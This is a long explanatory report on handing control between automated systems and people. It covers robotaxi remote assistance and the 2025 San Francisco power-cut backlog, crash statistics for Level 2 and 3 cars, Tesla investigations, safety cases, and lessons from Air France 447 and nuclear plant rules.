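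Motional's reply to Markey describes a typical request. A car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls, detects uncertainty and stops. It then sends staff in Las Vegas a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage. The software checks the road again and carries out the manoeuvre only if the way is clear. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays put and Motional may send someone to it.

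Waymo's cars may keep driving while they wait for a remote agent to reply. Waymo told Markey that a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

Remote assistance avoids much of the difficulty of handovers at Levels 2 and 3. The car can usually wait for help, so nobody has to look up from a film, understand the scene and steer within ten seconds. This is close to Zilberstein's strong semi-autonomy, in which a system stays safe even if help comes late. The company also chooses, trains and supervises its agents, which a carmaker cannot do with its customers. Waymo's agents must requalify every six months and may not bring phones onto the operations floor.

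Remote agents get more practice with odd situations than a car owner does, but they see little ordinary driving. An agent who joins through the cameras has not watched the minutes before the request, much like Bainbridge's plant operator who must take over suddenly. An agent who approves the car's proposed plans all day may also become complacent and stop checking them properly if they are nearly always right. Waymo checks a sample of its agents' answers, but it gave no error rate in its reply to Markey.

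Markey's office cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Yet the companies had all told the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can do that when the advice conflicts with something it has detected. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. But a car is much less likely to catch a mistake about the thing it was unsure of.

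### Staffing, request rates and response times

Waymo replied that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines. A more senior team, all in the United States, handled collisions and dealt with the police. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

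None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars request help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, though it said requests per mile had fallen as its software improved.

Waymo's staffing sets a rough upper limit on how often remote agents can answer its cars. The cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, since agents need some idle time, and it could be far lower.

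Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its cars' requests for help in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. It attributes the fall to better lane-changing and avoidance, but these shares don't measure how often its cars ask for help overall.

Typical one-way network delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds for May Mobility's cars to 300 milliseconds for Motional's. Waymo reported medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Markey's office considers such delays a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is a poor guide to remote assistance, because an agent needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply. A car may wait much longer for an agent to become free.

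### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes check with a remote agent first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

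Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars' confirmation requests rose far above their usual level. Remote agents fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began clearing its cars from the streets.

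Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as the heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire.

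Emergency dispatchers trying to report stuck cars called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls lasted more than two and a half hours in total, and dispatchers spent most of that time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The surge in requests from the cars that had left them stranded also slowed answers on the hotline, according to a summary of a later hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

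Waiting kept each taxi out of a junction it was unsure about, but shifted some of the risk to other people. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that merely pauses in traffic until help arrives belongs at Level 4. He thinks a Level 4 car should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while it waits. He wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

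Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. Waymo explained that it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that the power company had been too optimistic about restoring power, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there attribute dark signals to the outage and send fewer confirmation requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had improved staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

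### Why staffing for an ordinary day fails

An example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. The fleet and staff are about the size of Waymo's in early 2026, but the rates are invented.

Suppose 3,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes on average, for a total of 100 requests a minute. If an agent needs 30 seconds for each, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day the cars run into trouble independently, so the standard deviation is the square root of the average, or 10 requests a minute. More than 140 requests would arrive in about one minute in 16,000, or once every 11 days, and the agents would soon catch up.

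Then the lights go out in an area with 800 of the cars. Each now sends an extra request every eight minutes, which adds 100 requests a minute. Now 200 requests arrive each minute and 140 are answered, so the backlog at first grows by 60 a minute. It grows more slowly later because waiting cars send no new requests.

| Minutes after the lights fail | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
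| 1 | 60 | 0.4 minutes |
| 5 | 240 | 1.7 minutes |
| 10 | 380 | 2.7 minutes |
| 30 | 560 | 4.0 minutes |

If all requests join one queue, about two in five of the cars waiting after ten minutes are in places where the lights still work. The example leaves out the cars stuck behind a waiting taxi. These would make the traffic worse and might prompt more requests.

A six-hour power outage once a year would raise the yearly average number of requests by less than 0.1%, so a company that staffed for the average would hardly account for it. To keep up during the outage, the company would need at least 100 agents within minutes, 30 more than it had on duty. Its existing staff could also keep up if the extra requests fell by more than 60%. Waymo's blackout marking is meant to reduce these requests.

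That remedy works only for causes the company has anticipated. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco, among crowds at a fireworks show, and trapped the city's shuttle buses. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) does not report whether a backlog of requests caused this, but a large crowd can leave many cars needing help at once, just as dark signals can. An earthquake might also cut the cars off from their agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December power cut also disrupted mobile networks.

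### Objections and rules

The best argument for remote assistance is that a small trained staff can support a large fleet without anyone having to rescue a moving car. But the staff can help only if the car requests help. California barred Waymo from its freeways from November 11, 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then recalled its whole fleet to fix how the cars handle closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) does not mention whether remote staff played any part. If the cars misread these scenes without detecting a problem, these were silent failures that more remote staff would not have prevented.

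Politicians have focused on where the agents work. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) published a letter urging a federal investigation of remote staff based abroad, and Markey's office objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a Philippine driving licence. Waymo answers that it trains them on US road rules, and one of its managers told the San Francisco hearing that their location had no bearing on the trouble during the power cut. That is plausible, since the trouble was a shortage of free agents. Knowing the rules where the car is driving could still matter when an agent answers a question about a school bus.

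The industry's 2023 guidance limits remote assistance to information and advice. An outside auditor checked Waymo against it in 2025, but companies follow it voluntarily. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco power cut showed a need to regulate remote operation. No federal standard existed when the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported its findings, and the office promised a bill covering remote agents' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting.

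California requires training for remote staff. A state law, AB 1777, also required operators, by July 1, 2026, to let first responders reach a human by phone within 30 seconds. San Francisco wants the state to also require emergency plans that grow with fleet size and that companies test in exercises with city agencies.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from cars. Limiting how long a car may block a traffic lane while it waits for an answer would address the December failure more directly than limiting network delay.

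## Testing whether car and driver are safe together

A carmaker cannot choose its customers the way a robotaxi company chooses its remote staff, so it has to find out how its system performs with ordinary drivers.

A car and driver that each perform well in separate tests may still be unsafe together. Suppose that a car's cruise control fails to brake for one stopped vehicle in 10,000, and that people driving by hand overlook one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, both would miss a stopped vehicle only once in 10 million encounters. But drivers watch the road less when the automation is reliable, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the camera at the same time. If drivers overlook one in 20 of the vehicles that the car misses, both miss one in 200,000, which is 50 times as many. To find out how often drivers actually overlook the vehicles that the car misses, a developer has to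 test the car and driver together.

### Simulators and test tracks

Developers usually start with a simulator, where every participant faces the same failure and it can't hurt anyone. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulator experiment at San José State University in which 40 people sat in a real BMW 6 Series surrounded by a 220-degree curved screen. The researchers studied how age, speed and the timing of the failure affected participants' reactions and how far they drifted.

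*What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, from the same university, reports that more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking after they took over. A third of those drivers later said they had braked, so an investigator who had only the drivers' accounts would have got some of these events badly wrong. Everyone received a sound and a visual warning, but half did not notice the visual one.

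A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same numbers as a real road, and relative validity if it gives the same ranking, such as phones delaying drivers more than conversation does. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two warning sounds, but not for deciding whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver to take over. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared takeover times in a simulator with those in a Tesla on public roads and found a strong correlation. However, they tested only non-urgent requests, because staging an emergency in real traffic would be too dangerous.

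A test track adds real brakes and sensors, and drivers feel some fear, but the results apply only to the situations the testers stage. Before the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, Ford's Mustang Mach-E had done well in American and European tests of its collision warning and automatic braking. According to the NTSB, the American tests with a stopped vehicle went no faster than 45 mph for the warning and 25 mph for the braking, and the European ones went up to about 50 mph. The cars in the crashes were traveling at 72 and 75 mph. IIHS has since raised its top test speed to 43 mph.

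### Takeovers by professional test drivers

Next, the developer sends the car onto public roads with a trained employee in the driving seat. In California, companies testing systems at Level 3 or above have had to report how often the automation disengaged. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi studied how quickly the employees in these tests took control, using data from 2014 to 2017.

Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72-second average that Zhang and colleagues found across 129 studies. Liang and colleagues took the gap as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results.

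Differences between the drivers probably explain much of the gap. Test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, while many participants in the experiments were reading or using a phone. Holding a device adds 1.33 seconds on average in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so distraction could produce a difference about the size of the 1.58-second gap even if simulators were perfectly realistic.

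Later reports from California also suggest that test drivers are unusually watchful. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that the human driver, rather than the car, started 86% of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, sometimes purely out of caution.

The setting may still have made a difference, and the companies may also have started and stopped the clock at different points. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same people on the same task in both a simulator and a real car. Until then, 1.14 seconds is best read as a figure for professionals who are expecting trouble.

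Disengagement counts are hard to interpret because they depend on how cautious the drivers are. A company whose drivers intervene early will report more disengagements than one whose drivers wait, even if its software is better. Developers can re-run an intervention in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave.

A supervised trial can reveal faults in the car and measures how safe the car is with a test driver, but it provides little evidence of how safe the car is with a customer who has owned it for a year.

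### How many miles would settle it

Road trials are also too short to measure death rates. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive, starting from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If *R* is the chance of completing one mile without a death, the chance of completing *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. Testers who see no deaths in *n* miles can therefore claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* = 1 − *Rⁿ*. Rearranging gives:

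*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is −2.996. At the human death rate, *R* is 0.9999999891 and its logarithm is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives 275 million miles.

The table shows how long Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take to cover such distances, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The rows for one death and for injuries extend their calculation.

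| What the testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, with one death in the test | 435 million | 20 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| No more than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, with none in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

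Injuries are common enough to measure in a trial, but deaths are too rare. GM's test vehicles covered five million miles in eight months, and at that pace they would need about 37 years to reach 275 million.

Since Kalra and Paddock wrote, large commercial fleets have made it much quicker to drive 275 million miles. Waymo's cars would take about 16 months at their early 2026 rate of four million miles a week, and Tesla owners cover such distances much faster. But these miles accumulate after the public has started using the system, too late to help decide whether to release it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma, in which early release might make the cars safer sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash after an early crash could stop the industry.

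Three things make it harder to calculate how many test miles a semi-automated car needs. Makers change the software several times a year, and it is unclear how many of the miles driven on an old version should count towards the new one. Drivers' behaviour also changes as they get used to the system. And since motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, a motorway system has to be tested against a lower death rate. Halving that rate would double the miles needed.

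The formula also shows that an experiment without crashes can prove little about safety. In the Delft simulator study, 57 drivers each took over nine times, and none of the 513 takeovers ended in a crash. Even if the takeovers were all independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate of one crash in every 171 takeovers.

### Emergency braking works, but Level 2 adds little that anyone can measure

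Once a system is on sale, researchers can compare crash records for similar cars with and without it. This method has produced good evidence for automatic emergency braking, where the human drives and the system brakes only when needed. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found in 2017 that cars with both collision warning and automatic braking had 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than the same models without them. A 2022 study by carmakers and the US government found a 49% reduction.

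Braking can save a life even when it doesn't prevent the crash. According to the NTSB, a car travelling at 74 mph that brakes as hard as possible from 146 feet (45 metres) behind a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. In a study of US crashes that the NTSB cites, the probability of a serious or fatal injury falls from about 76% at the higher speed to less than 1% at the lower.

In 2024, Cicchino used similar methods to compare Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had Level 2 with the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. After Cicchino allowed for other differences, such as better headlights, the cars with Level 2 did not crash less often. IIHS concluded that Level 2 is a convenience feature. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), found no clear extra benefit in insurance claims for the Rogue either.

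These studies compare cars with and without the feature, regardless of whether the driver was using it at the time of the crash. If 10% of an owner's crashes would happen in conditions where the system is on, and it prevented a fifth of those, total crashes would fall by only 2%. A study could easily miss a rise or fall that small. The cars are also old, and none had the camera monitoring or hands-free driving of newer systems.

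The results show that emergency braking improves safety far more than Level 2 does, but not that Level 2 is harmless or useless. Manufacturers that sell the two together should not credit Level 2 with the benefit of emergency braking. In March 2026 the NTSB still considered it uncertain whether Level 2 adds any safety benefit.

### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, one every 993,000 miles in Teslas not using it, and one every 702,000 miles for US drivers overall.

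Autopilot's miles come disproportionately from motorways, where crashes are rarer whoever is driving. If, for illustration, every car crashed once per two million miles on motorways and once per 500,000 miles elsewhere, with or without automation, a system used only on motorways would average four times as many miles per crash as cars driven only on other roads, even though it made driving no safer.

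| | Share of miles on motorways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With automation | 95% | 1.74 million |
| Without automation | 25% | 615,000 |

The automation appears almost three times as safe although it has no effect at all.

In Tesla's figures the difference is more than sixfold, so road type may not explain all of it. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off in heavy rain or confusing traffic, so the harder miles are counted as miles without Autopilot. The comparison with US drivers has further problems. Teslas are newer than the average car and have automatic braking, and their owners differ in age and income. Tesla also counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, whereas national statistics include less severe ones. The researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and driver age, and most of Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared.

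A fair comparison would match miles by road, weather, time of day and driver. Only Tesla has the data to attempt this. In July 2026 the US regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Those totals would let NHTSA calculate crash rates, but not break them down by type of road.

### What US crash reports leave out

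Since July 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of cars with driving automation. They must report a crash of a car with a Level 2 system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. The report is due within five days of the company learning of the crash.

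Companies can only report crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when investigators called. Its cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had deployed.

By December 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35 and nine makers fewer than ten each. The NTSB found that 83% of Tesla's reports came from data its cars had transmitted automatically. Without any maker's automatic reports, Tesla's share would fall to a little over half, although some of those crashes would have come to light in other ways. More than half of new cars from the other large makers can have Level 2 capability, so the NTSB thinks that many crashes go unreported.

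The counts therefore cannot rank makers by safety. They also cannot be converted into crash rates per mile, because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive with the system on. The NTSB asked for those mileages in 2017 without success. It now wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of crashes automatically and to record what the automation was doing. The European Union already requires event recorders that capture the state of safety systems.

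Even Tesla's crash reports have sometimes arrived months after the crash, which led NHTSA to open an audit in 2025 (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

The regulator sees crash details that the public does not. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describe fatal crashes whose federal records list the automation as engaged but withhold other details.

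A driver-assistance system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it. In June 2026 a Tesla, reportedly with driver assistance on, hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators later said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). That makes the software a less likely cause, but it does not by itself explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Investigators need to ask, because drivers can accelerate and remember braking, as the San José drivers did.

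### The investigations into Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). It also runs broader inquiries into possible defects. Several of these inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable system, which also handles city streets but is still Level 2.

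| Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Whether the 2023 Autopilot recall worked | Apparently still open |
| FSD in glare, fog and dust | Upgraded in March 2026; more data requested in July |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | Opened in October 2025; Tesla sought more time in January 2026 |
| Unexpected braking | Closed in July 2026 |

The Autopilot recall concerned the driver as much as the car. NHTSA quotes Tesla as acknowledging that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla changed the software to require more attention from drivers, but NHTSA then identified 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between the old and updated software in when driver warnings began.

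NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, and software is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs them and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine. In its July letter, NHTSA added that the drivers may not have known that the system was performing poorly or that they were responsible for stepping in.

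Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that this inquiry now covers 3.2 million cars and that NHTSA is examining six more crashes. The inquiry is at the stage required before NHTSA can seek a recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the cars are defective.

The inquiry into traffic violations such as running red lights covers about 2.88 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA (2026) that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA closed the braking inquiry, which covered 695,000 cars, because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Needless braking annoyed many owners, but it seems to have done less harm than missed hazards.

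### Level 3 and the use of safety cases

Level 3 systems have hardly any crash record to study. Few people bought the cars, the systems worked only in narrow conditions, and the makers have not published how far customers drove with the systems on. If 10,000 owners each used Level 3 for 1,000 miles a year, they would need more than 27 years to cover 275 million miles. A lack of known deaths is therefore very weak evidence that the systems are safe, especially as crashes in slow traffic jams seldom kill anyone.

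When direct evidence is this thin, a developer can set out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require one. For a Level 3 motorway system, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices when it is leaving its operating conditions | Track tests and recorded drives | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
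| Drivers respond within ten seconds | Simulator and road experiments | Owners who have gone months without a request |
| The car stops safely if they do not | Track tests | Traffic behind it on a real motorway |
| Silent failures are rare enough | Supervised trials | Rates too low for a trial to measure |

Writing the argument down exposes the assumptions that connect the car's performance to the driver's, and lets the maker check them after launch. If the argument assumes that 99.7% of drivers respond within ten seconds, but data from customers' cars show that only 97% do, the maker knows that ten times as many drivers as planned are relying on the car to stop. It can then lower the top speed or withdraw the feature without waiting for enough deaths to calculate a reliable death rate.

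A safety case can also make a system look safer than it is, because the people who write it usually want the system approved. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because those who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Uber's safety case for its test cars had a similar flaw, because it relied on an operator whose attention nobody was adequately checking. An independent reviewer should therefore examine the claims about people most closely and ask for evidence from drivers like those who will use the car.

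## How aircraft and nuclear plants plan for handing control to people

Airlines and nuclear power stations relied on people to take over from machines long before carmakers did. Their experience helps to show which problems arise because drivers are untrained and which also affect professionals.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes the accident that followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

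At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure an aircraft's speed through the air. The computers detected conflicting speeds, and the autopilot switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

| Time since the autopilot switched off | What happened |
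|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot took the controls and soon pulled the nose up |
| 11 s | The other said that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovered; the aircraft was near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously; the pilot flying set full thrust and kept raising the nose |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returned; the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
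| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The pilot took over almost at once, which would have been an excellent result in a study of takeover times. But his inputs were abrupt and far too large for that altitude, and in less than a minute the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly normally.

The crew also had no time budget, not even a Level 3 driver's ten seconds, because the autopilot's warning came as it stopped flying.

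The crew needed only to set a known nose angle and engine thrust, which lets a pilot fly safely without speed displays. The displays were wrong for 61 seconds at most. The BEA looked at seventeen similar events that other crews had survived. Those crews had also found the situation hard to analyse, rarely used the official procedure and often distrusted the stall warning, but some had concentrated first on nose angle and thrust.

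These recoveries show how useful a human fallback can be, even when people only partly understand the fault. But because no earlier event had led to a serious deviation from the flight path, the airline, Airbus and the authorities thought the procedure kept the risk under control, and did not notice that crews were repeatedly failing to use it.

### Why the pilots did not recognise the stall

Several systems on the aircraft had detected the source of the problem, but the crew received no message that the measured speeds differed. The messages they did receive listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots worry about flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and then came back with an instruction to raise the nose.

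The stall warning was misleading too. The computers rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning stopped. So during the stall, the warning stopped when the aircraft was in the worst condition and came back when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up again.

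This only partly supports Norman's case for better feedback, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds and neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA suggests they may not have registered it among the other alarms, or may have thought it was false.

A second pilot helped less than one might expect. He noticed the climb and told his colleague to descend, then went back to working out what had failed. Each pilot had his own sidestick and could not easily see how the other was moving his.

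Airlines and manufacturers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that a crew that suddenly stops understanding the situation can fail at both steps, so the steps are not independent safeguards.

### Training for manual flying and surprise

The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, and his colleague had 6,547. Both had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude, in a scenario they knew about and without the flood of messages. Neither had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. They had also practised stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response.

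Air France added a simulator session that summer on unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flight with the reduced protections, and the approach to a stall. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator require high-altitude stall exercises and add surprise to training scenarios. European and US regulators have since made startle and surprise part of the training for recovering from dangerous flight attitudes, according to Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*.

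Pilots also need to practice ordinary hand-flying, because the skill fades without use, as Bainbridge warned. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, which recommends that surgeons adopt aviation's approach, notes that the US regulator has repeatedly told airlines to maintain pilots' manual skills.

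There is reasonable evidence that startle is a problem, but much less that the new training solves it. Chen and colleagues put 26 professional pilots through eight simulated flights, with events such as an engine failure, a lightning strike and a false stall alarm. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked a button once for each odd number and twice for each even one. Those who reported being more startled answered more slowly, while surprise had no significant link with speed. The pilots flew alone in a simulated light aircraft, and the experiment did not test any training.

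*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that practising varied, unexpected scenarios could reduce the fear such events cause. That is plausible, but pilots will be less surprised by a simulator exercise if they know it will contain a surprise.

Accident statistics also cannot show whether better training helped pilots handle similar emergencies, because regulators restricted the probes that were prone to icing at about the same time as airlines improved training. Crews continued to make other mistakes in supervising automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* cites the crash of Asiana Airlines 214 at San Francisco in 2013, when the crew let the aircraft get too slow on approach. They expected the automatic throttle to hold the speed, but it was in a mode that did not.

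Responsibility for the Air France 447 crash is still in dispute. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court reversed an earlier acquittal and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, the court did not rule out pilot errors but found that the crew had not been sufficiently prepared. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court and noted that the public prosecutor had taken the opposite view.

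### A crew that had time to think

On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through wiring and fuel lines in the wing, and so many warnings appeared that the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures. The landing-distance software could not calculate a valid result for the damage they entered. The runway was dry, so they removed the allowances for a wet one, and the software then showed that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled, then landed it with all 469 people on board unhurt.

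No designer had written a procedure for that combination of faults, so the pilots had to judge which instructions still made sense. They also had advantages that the Air France crew lacked. The aircraft remained controllable while they thought, and five pilots were in the cockpit because the flight included a check of the captain.

### The 30-minute rule at nuclear plants

Nuclear designers try to guarantee that kind of time in advance. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says plant safety should not depend on any human action for about 30 minutes after a safety system starts. If a fault could become dangerous sooner, the safety systems should start automatically and have enough capacity to control it without human help. A cooling tank, for example, must hold enough water that nobody has to refill it early on.

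The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a similar approach. In the guidance that ONR quotes, it suggests that an analysis might assume operators take no action from the control room for the first 30 minutes after a fault, and none elsewhere on the site for the first 60. The 30-minute figure is based on the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress and facing many alarms, so designers should not rely on them then. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need.

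Suppose a plant alerts its operators to a fault at noon, and analysts estimate that the operators need 12 minutes to diagnose it and plan a response. The designer cannot count on any action before 12:30, because the minimum allowance is 30 minutes. If the action takes ten minutes, the analysis must show that finishing at 12:40 is soon enough. If diagnosis and planning would take 45 minutes, the designer cannot count on any action before 12:45. The plant's owner must also show that the operators can do the task reliably.

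The rule has several limits:

- It covers the faults that a plant's designers must plan for. Analyses of more severe accidents use realistic estimates of operators' response times instead.
- For ONR, the clock starts when the plant alerts the operators. For the association of western European regulators, it starts with the fault itself, which gives operators less time if the alert comes late.
- Older plants may rely on earlier action if the owner can justify it. The alarm must then be unmistakable, the task simple and the training regular.
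- Operators may act within the 30 minutes to start a safety system or to restore one that has failed. They should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut back the flow within about five minutes, and part of the core melted.

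### What carries over to cars

The table compares the three settings. The entries describe typical arrangements, and the nuclear column follows the British guide.

| | Level 3 car | Airliner | Nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually ten seconds before the car begins to stop | From seconds to hours, depending on the fault | At least 30 minutes for the faults in the design |
| Operator's training | An ordinary driving licence | Training for the aircraft type, with regular checks | Training for the plant and its procedures |
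| Number of people | One | At least two pilots | A control-room team |
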